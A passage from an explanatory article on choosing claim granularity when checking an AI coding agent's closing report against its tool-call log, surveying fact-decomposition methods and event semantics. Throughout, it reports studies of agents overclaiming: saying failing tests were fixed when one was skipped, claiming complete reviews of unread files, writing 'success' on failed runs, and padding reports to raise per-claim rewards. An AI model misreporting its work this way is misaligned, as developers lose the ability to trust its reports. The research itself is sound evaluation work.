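# Choosing the size of claims when checking an AI agent's report of its actions

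## What a claim in an agent's report is, and why its size matters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and query databases, and reads the results. When it finishes a task, it usually sends the person who set the task a short message describing what it did. Claim-level checking tests whether that message is accurate. A program splits the message into separate statements, called claims, and compares each one with a record of what happened.

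A single claim in an agent's report can cover everything the agent did in an afternoon, or only the fact that it opened a certain file. The size of a claim is usually called its granularity, with coarse claims containing more than fine ones. Granularity affects which errors a check can find and, where developers use the results to train the model, what the model learns to write. Researchers developed most methods for splitting text into claims using encyclopedic writing such as biographies. Evidence about agents' own reports is more recent and comes almost entirely from software development.

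### Agents, trajectories and reports

The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, gives it the task, runs its tool calls, returns the results and keeps a log. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of one run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The guide distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent might end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

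An agent's report is its closing message. A checker has to compare it with the earlier trajectory, some of which is also the agent's own prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) therefore separates three records of a coding session: the plan the agent states, the log of tool calls it executes, and the report it writes. The log is better evidence than the plan and the report, which the agent writes, because the harness records the calls as they happen.

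Reports leave out most of what is in the log. Across 5,851 real developer sessions with 355,942 tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Many of these omissions are harmless, since readers don't want to read about every file an agent opened. But they limit claim-level checking, which covers only what the agent chose to mention.

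People still rely on these reports. A developer hands off a task, does something else, and comes back to read the report. An agent that resumes the work in a later session may have little other information. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

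### From report to verdicts, and from verdicts to rewards

Yang and colleagues define a claim as a checkable statement within a report. To check a report, a decomposer, usually a language model, splits it into claims. A verifier, either another model or an ordinary program, then compares each claim with the trajectory and gives it a verdict. "I ran the tests" is supported if the log contains a test command and its output. It is contradicted if the log is complete and contains no such command. "The new version is live" stays unresolved if the log ends with an upload and nobody checked the server.

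In the annotation rules of Yang and colleagues, a claim is faithful only if the records support its scope, its conditions and the version of the work it refers to. It is unfaithful if the records contradict it, or if the agent asserts something identifiable that goes beyond what the records establish, even if nothing proves it false. The lack of a test is not enough to make a claim unfaithful, and claims whose evidence is missing stay unresolved.

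Verdicts can help a human reviewer or be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For coding agents, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests, which check the code but not the agent's message. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard test results as the most reliable signal for software-engineering tasks.

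Some designers deliberately exclude the agent's message from scoring. The training environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) computes the score from its own log of what a formal verification tool returned, so a model gets the same reward whether it admits failure or falsely claims success. This removes one incentive to lie but does not train the model to be honest.

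A per-claim reward, computed from the verdicts on the separate claims, would train the agent's reporting. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task, with feedback that names the claim, the discrepancy and the record that establishes it. They add that nobody has yet shown that such feedback makes reports more faithful without reducing progress on the task. A per-claim reward also depends on the decomposer, which determines which claims there are to count.

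### An example run

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a small software project. The agent works for a while and finishes with this report: "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs." The trajectory establishes four facts:

- Four tests failed at the start.
- The agent changed the code, and three of the four tests then passed.
- The agent marked the fourth test as skipped, so the test program passes over it without running it.
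- The agent updated README.md, the only document that describes the changed function.

The report is accurate about the docs but only three-quarters true about the tests. The developer most needs to know what happened with the fourth test, because the fault behind it may still be in the code and no test will now catch it.

If a strict verifier treats the whole sentence as one claim, it calls the claim contradicted, since "the failing tests" covers all four and the agent fixed only three. A developer who receives that verdict cannot tell whether the problem is in the tests or the docs, and may spend time rechecking a README that is fine. The verdict would be the same if the agent had fixed nothing and never opened README.md. A lenient verifier might call the sentence supported because the agent fixed three tests and the README is correct, but that verdict hides the skipped test. Either verdict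 is defensible, because the sentence contains more than one thing to judge. A single verdict is also a crude training signal, because an agent that makes one error in a mostly accurate report gets the same treatment as an agent that fabricates the whole report.

Splitting the sentence at the "and" already shows the developer where to look, because "I fixed the failing tests" is contradicted and "I updated the docs" is supported.

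Claims can be split even further. A decomposer told to write the smallest possible statements might produce these: the project had tests; some tests failed; the agent edited a source file; the agent changed a function; README.md exists; the agent edited README.md; README.md describes the function; and a separate statement for each further test and edit. Nearly all of them are true, but most would be true of any agent that did some work on the project, whatever it wrote in its report. The developer sees a long list of statements marked true and perhaps one marked false, and would naturally conclude that the report is almost perfect.

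Some of these fragments also state things the agent never wrote. The report does not mention README.md by name, and a decomposer could get the names of the individual tests only from the trajectory. The verifier then grades the decomposer's reading of the log and credits the agent for the result.

Worse, splitting a claim can remove the false part altogether. Suppose the decomposer turns "I fixed the failing tests" into two small claims: tests were failing at the start, and no tests are failing at the end. Both are true even if the agent skipped a test instead of repairing the code, because a skipped test does not fail. The original claim was false because it implied that the agent had repaired the code behind every failure, and neither small claim includes that.

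The phrase "the failing tests" is a set claim, a claim about every member of a group. Agents often get these wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the runs where they had not opened every file they were asked to review.

### How often real reports mix true and false claims

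The example matters more if real reports mix true and false claims. Two large studies of real coding sessions provide evidence on whether they do.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers complain about. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories, using both agents built into code editors and agents run on the command line. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Filtering left 16,118 episodes, and human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

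Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaches of the developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common, and an episode can fall into several categories. Typically the agent claimed that work was complete when it was partial or unverified. In one session the developer asked the agent to re-verify a numbered task item by item. The agent answered that 10 out of 10 items were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column. The agent's answer was a coarse claim. Most of the ten items may well have been in place, but a single verdict on the whole answer could not show that.

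Tang and colleagues also report that misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of inaccurate self-reports among the remaining episodes rose. Within editor sessions alone, and within command-line sessions alone, the upward trend is not statistically significant. Command-line sessions have a higher share of inaccurate self-reports than editor sessions (26.66% against 20.36%) and occur mostly in the later months, so some of the rise could come from a changing mix of sessions. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour working code and completion-oriented answers, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure, but they cannot test this hypothesis with their data.

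By design, their count includes only problems that a developer noticed and objected to, so it omits false claims that nobody caught.

Yang and colleagues closed that gap by reading reports whether or not anyone had complained. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who opted into logging, and took one report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or impossible for them to classify, which left 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the annotations.

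They found unfaithful claims in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. They found none in the other 273.

To test an automatic detector, Yang and colleagues used 2,356 claims with a settled label from 409 of the reports, or about six claims per report. If the 62 reports with only one unfaithful claim were of typical length, each also had around five sound claims, which a single verdict on the whole report would discard.

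By a rough calculation, the detector's published error rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. These claims came from at most 162 reports, so the affected reports averaged about three each. They were unevenly spread, since the 57 worst reports must account for some 330 of them, or nearly six apiece. Those 57 reports were either much longer than usual or false almost throughout. The other affected reports usually mixed true and false claims.

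In the individual cases too, the unfaithful claim most often overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one that the developer's pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) was tracking. Another correctly reported creating four to-do files but gave the total as 14 when the folder held ten.

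It is uncertain how far the 37.24% generalises. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole corpus. The true share could be higher, because unresolved claims and claims the annotators never extracted may hide further problems. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers agreed to logging, so company code is absent. The figure is also not comparable with the 22.58% of Tang and colleagues, because theirs is a share of complaints and this is a share of reports. The two studies are not independent either, since SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed.

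The figure of six claims per report depends on who splits the reports into claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich worked on the same SWE-chat corpus and had a language model list every assertion about what the agent did, did not do or achieved. They got 20,641 claims from 5,450 reports, a little under four each. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of reports, because they took the last message of every session that had one, however slight, while Yang and colleagues screened a sample for accounts of actual work. But neither definition of a claim settles where one claim ends and the next begins. "A checkable statement" describes the whole example sentence about the tests and the docs, each half of it, and "README.md exists".

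## How encyclopedic text is split into atomic facts

Researchers who check long texts usually split them into atomic facts, which are claims that each contain a single piece of information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave this convention its current form while measuring the accuracy of short biographies written by language models, and most later conventions amend it. The experiments behind these conventions used biographies, Wikipedia sentences and answers to general questions, never an agent's report.

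### Atomic facts and factual precision

Min and colleagues found that each sentence ChatGPT wrote contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some earlier researchers accepted a sentence only if the evidence supported every part of it, so a biography with one error in each sentence scored zero, the same as an invented one. Others added a label for partial support, but annotators can disagree about what counts as partial. An atomic fact is small enough to judge as supported or not, and a text can then get partial credit according to the share of its facts that are supported.

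Min and colleagues asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, and human annotators revised the split. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words yielded about 35 facts.

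The score for a text $y$, checked against a knowledge source $C$, is its factual precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of atomic facts in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the requests it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score.

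Precision does not measure what the text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An agent's report that omits a skipped test could score just as well.

The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has the same weight, and that information in the source neither conflicts nor overlaps. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the two roughly satisfy these assumptions, but even there they did not always hold. When the researchers examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, and in one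 case Wikipedia contradicted itself.

Weighting every fact equally suits biographies better than agents' reports. In the example run, "README.md exists" would count as much as "the agent repaired the code behind all four failures".

### One sentence under several conventions

Later researchers kept the idea of a small claim but disagreed about how much context it should keep. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The sentence qualifies the population figure with a date and a limit on whom to count. Cut down to one piece of information, it becomes "France has a population of 64.5 million". A source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher number, so a verifier could reject the shortened claim even though the original sentence was correct.

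In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 six worked examples and told it to segment each sentence into individual facts, then checked those facts against the web articles that Wikipedia cites. The sentences averaged 27 words and yielded three claims each. The method has no explicit rule for qualifiers, so whether the date in the France sentence would stay with the population figure depends on what the model infers from the examples.

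Crowd workers judged that 92.3% of the splits covered everything in the sentence and that 97.7% of the resulting claims were correct. The errors included some that Kamoi and colleagues expected to be hard to fix. In one case, GPT-3.5 split a sentence about Elisabeth Murdoch setting up the company Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster into two claims, that she set up the company and that she quit. This lost the order of events, since both claims would be true even if she had set up the company before quitting.

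*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, because most text contains opinions, advice and other statements that no source can confirm. FActScore, by contrast, treats every claim as checkable. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, quotes the definition of a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with all the modifiers, such as time and place, that identify it. Under this convention the France sentence stays whole.

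VeriScore also penalises texts that contain too few facts, by combining precision with a recall term. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that this term depends on K, the number of correct claims expected for the type of text, set at the median for the tested models. Because K is a count of claims, it has to be recalculated when the decomposer changes.

*RefChecker* (2024) expresses each claim as a triple, a format from knowledge graphs that consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Its three verdicts correspond to supported, contradicted and unresolved. RefChecker needs three triples to represent the France sentence, and each repeats the population figure.

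TriQua stores the main assertion as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The verifier receives the triple with its qualifiers, which specify which population to look up, and marks the words that are wrong. Scoring counts the triple and each qualifier as separate units.

The table shows the score the France sentence would get under each of the three formats if it contained one error. The scores follow from the published rules, assuming a strict verifier.

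| Convention | Units in the sentence | Supported units if only the year is wrong | Supported units if only the figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (VeriScore) | 1 sentence with its modifiers | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| *RefChecker* | 3 triples | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Liu and colleagues (TriQua) | 1 triple and 2 qualifiers | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Liu and colleagues criticise VeriScore's convention because one wrong modifier makes the whole claim count as unsupported. TriQua counts a unit as unsupported only if it contains the words that the verifier marked, so it gives too much credit when the main assertion is false. If the verifier marks "64.5 million", the year and the exclusion still count as supported, although they qualify a false statement.

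*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as one that is indivisible, keeps enough information to match the original, is worth verifying, and makes sense without its surroundings. These requirements conflict in the France sentence, since a claim without the date is closer to indivisible but no longer matches the original.

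Zhang and colleagues' annotators split 2,484 factual Chinese sentences into 4,956 claims, or about two per sentence. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 per sentence in ChatGPT's English biographies. Models given only the definition of a claim rarely produced the same claims as the annotators, and needed many examples to follow the convention. GPT-3.5 scored 8.26 out of 100 on exact matches, while a small model trained on 350 of the annotated answers scored 41.12. The gap was similar on a looser measure of word overlap (27.64 against 63.52).

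### How the decomposer changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of decomposer matters. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, 500 from each, and split the same texts with several decomposers. They checked all the resulting claims against Wikipedia with the same verifier.

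Four of the decomposers were language model prompts with worked examples: Min and colleagues' prompt, one from *WiCE*, one that told the model to split as much as possible, and one that Wanner and colleagues wrote. Wanner and colleagues split the examples for their prompt by hand, using Donald Davidson's account of sentences about events and Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which every atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. Two other decomposers used a grammatical parse of the sentence. One gave the parse to the language model, and the other, PredPatt, cut the parse into pieces by rule and had a language model rewrite them as sentences. Wanner and colleagues also ran Min and colleagues' prompt with fewer examples.

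The table gives the averages over the 12 models.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports (DecompScore) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-split examples after Russell and Davidson | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| "Split as much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
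| PredPatt with rewriting | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a parse of the sentence | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same texts score from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on which decomposer splits them into claims. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. Without PredPatt, the scores lie between 33.0% and 35.3%. The finest decomposer makes more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both give the same average score.

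So the number of claims does not predict the average score. It can still change the score of a single text a great deal. Wanner and colleagues list the claims that each decomposer made from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, who earned a bachelor's and a master's degree from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. Suppose that the sentence had named the wrong institute and was otherwise correct:

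- The WiCE prompt makes four claims and names the institute in both claims about the degrees. Two of the four are false, so precision is 50%.
- The FActScore prompt makes nine claims, and three of them place the degrees at the institute. Precision is 67%.
- The decomposer with hand-split examples also makes nine claims but places the degrees at the institute only once. Precision is 89%.

Fine splitting gives a higher score here because the sentence has one mistake among many true details. When a whole sentence is invented, fine splitting turns each detail into another false claim and lowers the text's score. The two effects may cancel out in a large collection, which would explain the equal averages, though Wanner and colleagues did not test this.

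The choice of decomposer can also change how models rank. Under the FActScore prompt, Alpaca 7B is more accurate than Vicuna 7B (36.9% against 35.2%), but under the WiCE prompt it is slightly less accurate (33.7% against 34.0%). GPT-4 ranks first under every decomposer except PredPatt, where it ranks third.

Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentence supports, to choose among the decomposers. A language model judges support using only the original sentence as evidence, so a false claim still counts if the sentence supports it.

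DecompScore counts supported claims, so it rises by one when a decomposer splits one supported claim into two supported claims. Wanner and colleagues accept this preference for fine splitting because small claims show more precisely where a text departs from the source. They also read the splits themselves, and they concede that nobody knows the best score for a given passage.

DecompScore does not penalize repetitive or trivial claims. When the FActScore prompt splits the Nash sentence, six of the nine claims are about the two degrees, and four of those six mostly repeat the other two. The hand-split examples used for the winning decomposer include "She has work" and "Miller has been described". The source sentences support these claims, but hardly any reference could contradict them, which is also the problem with "README.md exists" in the example run. If a decomposer were chosen by DecompScore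 alone, an agent could raise a per-claim reward by padding its report with repetitive or trivial claims.

Wanner and colleagues also recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence does not support. This filter raised the average FActScore by 2.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the decomposer, so some of the errors attributed to the writing models came from the splitting. The same filter would remove the claims that name README.md from the example run.

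### Context lost in small claims

A claim can follow faithfully from its sentence and still mislead a verifier. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, in which she wins a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once a decomposer separates this claim from the rest of the text, a verifier can find support for it in a document about another Ann Jansson and accept it, although it is false of the footballer.

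Their remedy is to rewrite each atomic fact as a "molecular fact" that meets two criteria. It must identify its people, places and events without help from the surrounding text, and it must add as little as possible to do so. When several rewordings would work, the best is the one that the most documents could confirm. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both criteria. Adding her date of birth and her club would require evidence that many documents about her lack.

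Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 add a short description to a claim when it judged the claim's subject ambiguous. They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and was based on a document about the right person. Accuracy rose from 68.7% for the original atomic facts to 74.7% for the rewritten "molecular" ones. On false claims it rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, so the verifier still got most of them wrong.

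A simpler prompt, which only asked GPT-4 to make the claim stand alone, did slightly better overall (76.2%) but worse on false claims (33.6%). It also tended to add too much. In a sample of only 25 claims, human judges found 16% of its rewrites minimal, compared with 52% of the molecular facts.

Adding context to a claim can bring in a second fact, and the claim then fails if that fact is wrong. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that this could affect between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, depending on the prompt. A biography has dozens of claims, so even a low rate can mean that several errors in one text are counted against the wrong claims.

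### Counting qualifiers separately

TriQua tries to avoid this cost by showing the verifier the whole fact and splitting it only when counting. Its decomposer attaches a detail as a qualifier if the detail limits the main assertion, for example by time, place, cause or condition, while a general property of the person or thing becomes a separate triple. In 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data, Liu and colleagues extracted 3,565 facts, 44% of which had at least one qualifier. VeriScore extracted almost the same number of claims (3,567), but TriQua's total rises to 5,622 when qualifiers are counted as separate units.

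Some of those units are duplicates. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for the club Corinthians. TriQua may store each trophy as a triple with the club as its qualifier, which makes four units. The sentence contains only three pieces of information, so TriQua counts the repeated club once.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with human annotators' scores for the same biographies. They ran every method with five language models. The table shows the average gap from the human score in percentage points, from the best model to the worst.

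| Scoring method | Average gap from the human score |
|---|---|
| TriQua | 7.85 to 8.45 |
| TriQua without removing duplicates | 8.22 to 8.80 |
| VeriScore | 8.73 to 8.95 |
| RefChecker | 8.47 to 10.06 |
| TriQua with each fact counted whole | 9.20 to 10.07 |

TriQua came closest with all five models, but it beat VeriScore by less than one point each time. RefChecker ranked the biographies more accurately than TriQua with three of the five. Within TriQua, counting qualifiers separately narrowed the gap by one to two points, while removing duplicates narrowed it by about half a point or less.

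The human scores in this comparison are shares of atomic facts that annotators had split finely, so a method that counts small units will tend to score closer to them. The result shows that TriQua reproduces FActScore's convention well, but it is weaker evidence that the convention is right.

The fixed triple format did worse on longer answers about subjects such as business and virology. Two judge models found that 7% to 9% of RefChecker's triples did not follow from the text, compared with under 2% of TriQua's facts and 3% to 4% of VeriScore's claims. Liu and colleagues caution that such automatic judgments are noisy. These scores are also weak evidence of whether splitting improves verdicts, since checking each claim whole was the most accurate method overall on short claims that came with their evidence.

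### Where the conventions fail on an agent's report

All of these conventions were developed for cases where the reference text is fixed, the facts are about named things, and what is true does not change during checking. The example report, "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs", meets none of these conditions.

An agent's report is checked against its trajectory, which contains states that later ones replace. Early in the example log, the test program lists four failures. Near the end, it lists three passes and one skipped test. Both entries are accurate, but they conflict if a verifier reads them as statements about the project, which breaks the assumption that the source is consistent. Min and colleagues automated their check by retrieving passages related to each fact and asking a model whether the fact was true. On this log, the same procedure could retrieve the early failures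 as evidence about the final state.

Missing information also means something different in an agent's log than in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia does not mention that an actor appeared in a certain film, annotators mark the fact as unsupported. The harness logs every command, so if the log shows no run of the fourth test after the agent marked it as skipped, the agent did not run it. But the log cannot show whether the fault behind that test is still in the code. A choice between "supported" and "not supported" would hide the difference between the settled claim and the unresolved one.

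The agent's report contains few names that could be looked up in a reference work. "The failing tests", for example, refers to the four tests that failed at the start of the run. A decomposer following Gunjal and Durrett would add a description, such as "the four tests that failed before the agent changed any code". The number four appears only in the trajectory, so the decomposer would have to read the evidence before the verifier does. If it took its description from the end of the log instead, it might write "the three tests that now pass", which would make the false claim true.

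Triples do not help much either, because nearly every triple from an agent's report has the agent as its subject, and the content is in the verb. For example, "fixed" implies that a test failed earlier, that it passes now, and that the agent's code change made it pass.

The truth of "fixed" depends on two moments. Wanner and colleagues' example sentence about the actor Song Kang-ho's birth in 1967 is true whenever someone checks it, but "Four tests fail" was true when the agent started and false when it finished. TriQua has a qualifier for time, but its prompt limits the decomposer to what the text states, and the agent stated no time. Even with times added, checking separate claims about the start and the end would not reveal the skipped test in the example run. To reveal it, a single claim has to include both moments and the action that connects them.

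## How reports of actions are split, and the event as the unit

Researchers who check agents' reports have not settled on a unit, and most use something larger than an atomic fact. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) takes one claim of success or failure from each run. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives one verdict to each final report. Smyth and colleagues judge only how much of the material the agent claims to have reviewed, and Yang and colleagues judge separate claims.

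| Unit that gets a verdict | Used by | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success status of a run | Advani | Whether the agent claimed success on a task that failed | Which part failed, or whether the details are true when the task succeeded |
| Whole final report | Wang and colleagues | Whether the records contradict a claim of completion | How many statements are false, and which are sound |
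| Stated scope of a review | Smyth and colleagues | Whether the agent disclosed that it left files unread | Whether anything else in the report is true |
| Separate claims | Yang and colleagues | Which statements are false, and which records settle the matter | What the report leaves out |

The success status can be checked without a decomposer. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks whether the apps ended in the right state. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with a stated status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". Those agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the rate is out of date. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened.

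In tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Advani had to infer the status by searching the closing message for phrases that assert or deny completion. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 asserted success and 753 admitted failure, but the search could not classify the other 361. So even a single yes-or-no claim about the whole run was hard to identify in about a fifth of the messages. The counts cover only failed runs, so an agent that completed its task could misdescribe everything it did along the way without affecting them.

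A single large question can also be hard to answer. Advani gave tau2-bench trajectories to five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though one prompt told the model to verify five concrete criteria before answering. The models tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion.

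In AgentSWE, coding agents build or improve other agents. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the trajectories, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agents received during development. Forty reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted nine of them. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of these. One of the nine contradicted reports stated that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although the agent had recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also omitted four regressions that the agent had recorded. A single verdict on the whole report does not distinguish the false scores from the omission.

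Smyth and colleagues start from the record of the agent's actions instead of the text of its report. A program lists the files whose content never reached the agent. A language model then decides whether the report discloses the gap, omits it or falsely claims a complete review. This can catch an agent that says nothing about the unread files, which a check of separate claims would miss because there is no claim to extract. A second judge marks whether the report mentions each defect that the researchers planted. Neither judge would flag a report for also describing a bug that does not exist.

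Checking claims separately shows where an error is, but Yang and colleagues have no rule for how large a claim should be. One of their claims is the single word "Done", which covers a whole task, and another is a count of to-do files. The closest they come to a rule is merging repeated statements of the same proposition about the same state of the work. Philosophers and linguists have a theory of what holds the parts of an action sentence together, and it gives a more principled way to divide a report into claims.

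### Events in the logic of action sentences

In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked why a sentence about an action implies its own shorter versions. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight, then he buttered it in the bathroom with a knife, he buttered it in the bathroom, and he buttered it. Kennedy (2007) lists these inferences in the seminar notes *Introducing Events* and points out that the simplest analysis cannot explain them. If "buttered" is just a relation between Jones and the toast, the formula has no room for the bathroom or the knife. Adding a slot to the verb for each detail does not help much, because "buttered" with two slots and "buttered" with five would be different relations, and logic alone would not connect them.

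Qian and Amblard explain in *Event in Compositional Dynamic Semantics* (2011) that Davidson took action verbs to contain a hidden reference to an event. "John cries" means that there is an event, and the event is a crying by John. Terence Parsons developed the idea in 1990. He gave each participant in the event its own condition, and he distinguished an event that is under way from one that has culminated, or reached its natural end.

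On this analysis, "I fixed the failing tests" becomes

$$\exists e\,[\,\text{Fix}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e,a) \wedge \text{Object}(e,T) \wedge \text{Culminate}(e)\,]$$

where $a$ is the AI agent and $T$ is the set of failing tests. In words, there is an event $e$ that is a fixing, $a$ carried it out, it acted on $T$, and it ran to completion.

Every further detail adds a condition. "I fixed the failing tests on the release branch" adds $\text{On}(e, \text{release})$. An event that meets all the conditions also meets any subset of them, so if the sentence is true, it stays true without "on the release branch". But the shortened sentence can be true when the full one is false, as when the agent fixed the tests on a different branch. A decomposer that drops the modifier then turns a false claim into a weaker true one, and a per-claim reward would credit it.

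Dropping a modifier is only safe for the truth of a plain positive claim. Reports also contain negative claims, such as "I did not change any files in the config folder", which has the form

$$\neg\exists e\,[\,\text{Change}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e,a) \wedge \text{In}(e,\text{config})\,]$$

Without the folder, the claim is that the agent changed no files at all, which is stronger and false of nearly any agent that did some work. So a decomposer that drops qualifiers can make errors in either direction, depending on the form of the sentence.

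The condition on completion separates "fixed" from "worked on". Gantt, Glass and White (2021), in *Decomposing and Recomposing Event Structure*, describe the property behind this difference, which linguists call telicity. A telic event culminates in some change, such as a participant arriving somewhere or changing state. Running to the park is telic, and running around in the park is not. "I worked on the failing tests" has a formula with no culmination in it:

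$$\exists e\,[\,\text{Work}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e,a) \wedge \text{Object}(e,T)\,]$$

A single relevant edit in the trajectory is enough to support "worked on", but "fixed" also requires evidence about the tests after the edit. An agent that does some real work and then writes "fixed" has therefore claimed more than its edits alone can show.

The verb alone does not always show which meaning the writer intended. Gantt and colleagues point out that "I ran" can describe a completed event if the speaker always runs the same distance, and an open-ended one otherwise. They conclude that annotators have to label actual text, because a dictionary of verbs would get such cases wrong. Similarly, "I updated the docs" can mean that the agent changed something in the docs, or that the docs now match the code.

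"Fixed" also applies to tests one at a time. The sentence is true only if there was a completed fixing of each test:

$$\forall x \in T\;\exists e\,[\,\text{Fix}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e,a) \wedge \text{Object}(e,x) \wedge \text{Culminate}(e)\,]$$

In the example run, this holds for three of the four tests and fails for the one that the agent marked as skipped. Other verbs apply to the group as a unit. An agent that merged three files into one performed one merge, and the claim that it merged the first file means something different. In the web texts that Gantt and colleagues annotated, 4,812 descriptions of events with plural participants applied to each member and 4,876 applied to the group. A decomposer therefore has to look at the verb before splitting a set claim by its members.

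Event theory does not fix the size of an event. Gantt and colleagues note that "The contractors built the house" and a page about foundations, framing and plumbing can describe the same event. Likewise, "I migrated the database" may cover two hundred tool calls. A natural convention is to count each event named in the report as one unit, so the migration is one unit unless the agent lists its steps.

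If the agent does list them, the report contains both a whole and its parts, and one false step also makes the whole false. Such overlap is not rare in ordinary writing. Gantt and colleagues looked at 37,719 pairs of nearby event descriptions that overlapped in time. In about 13% of them one event was part of the other, and in another 6% both descriptions referred to the same event. Yang and colleagues' merging rule would catch only the second group.

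### One theory, two splitting rules

The formula for "I fixed the failing tests" is a list of conditions on one event. It suggests two incompatible ways to split the sentence, either into one claim per condition or into one claim per event, with all of that event's conditions kept together.

Wanner and colleagues chose the first option for biographies. Their decomposer treats events as individuals that have properties and stand in relations, so each condition in the formula can become a separate claim. It produced the most claims of all the decomposers they compared.

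*CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, also has a prompt it calls Davidsonian-inspired. The prompt's example splits a sentence about a blue motorcycle parked by doors with chipped paint into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". The verifier accepts the original sentence only if the evidence supports every fact.

Requiring every piece to be true does not restore the original meaning. The logic runs one way only:

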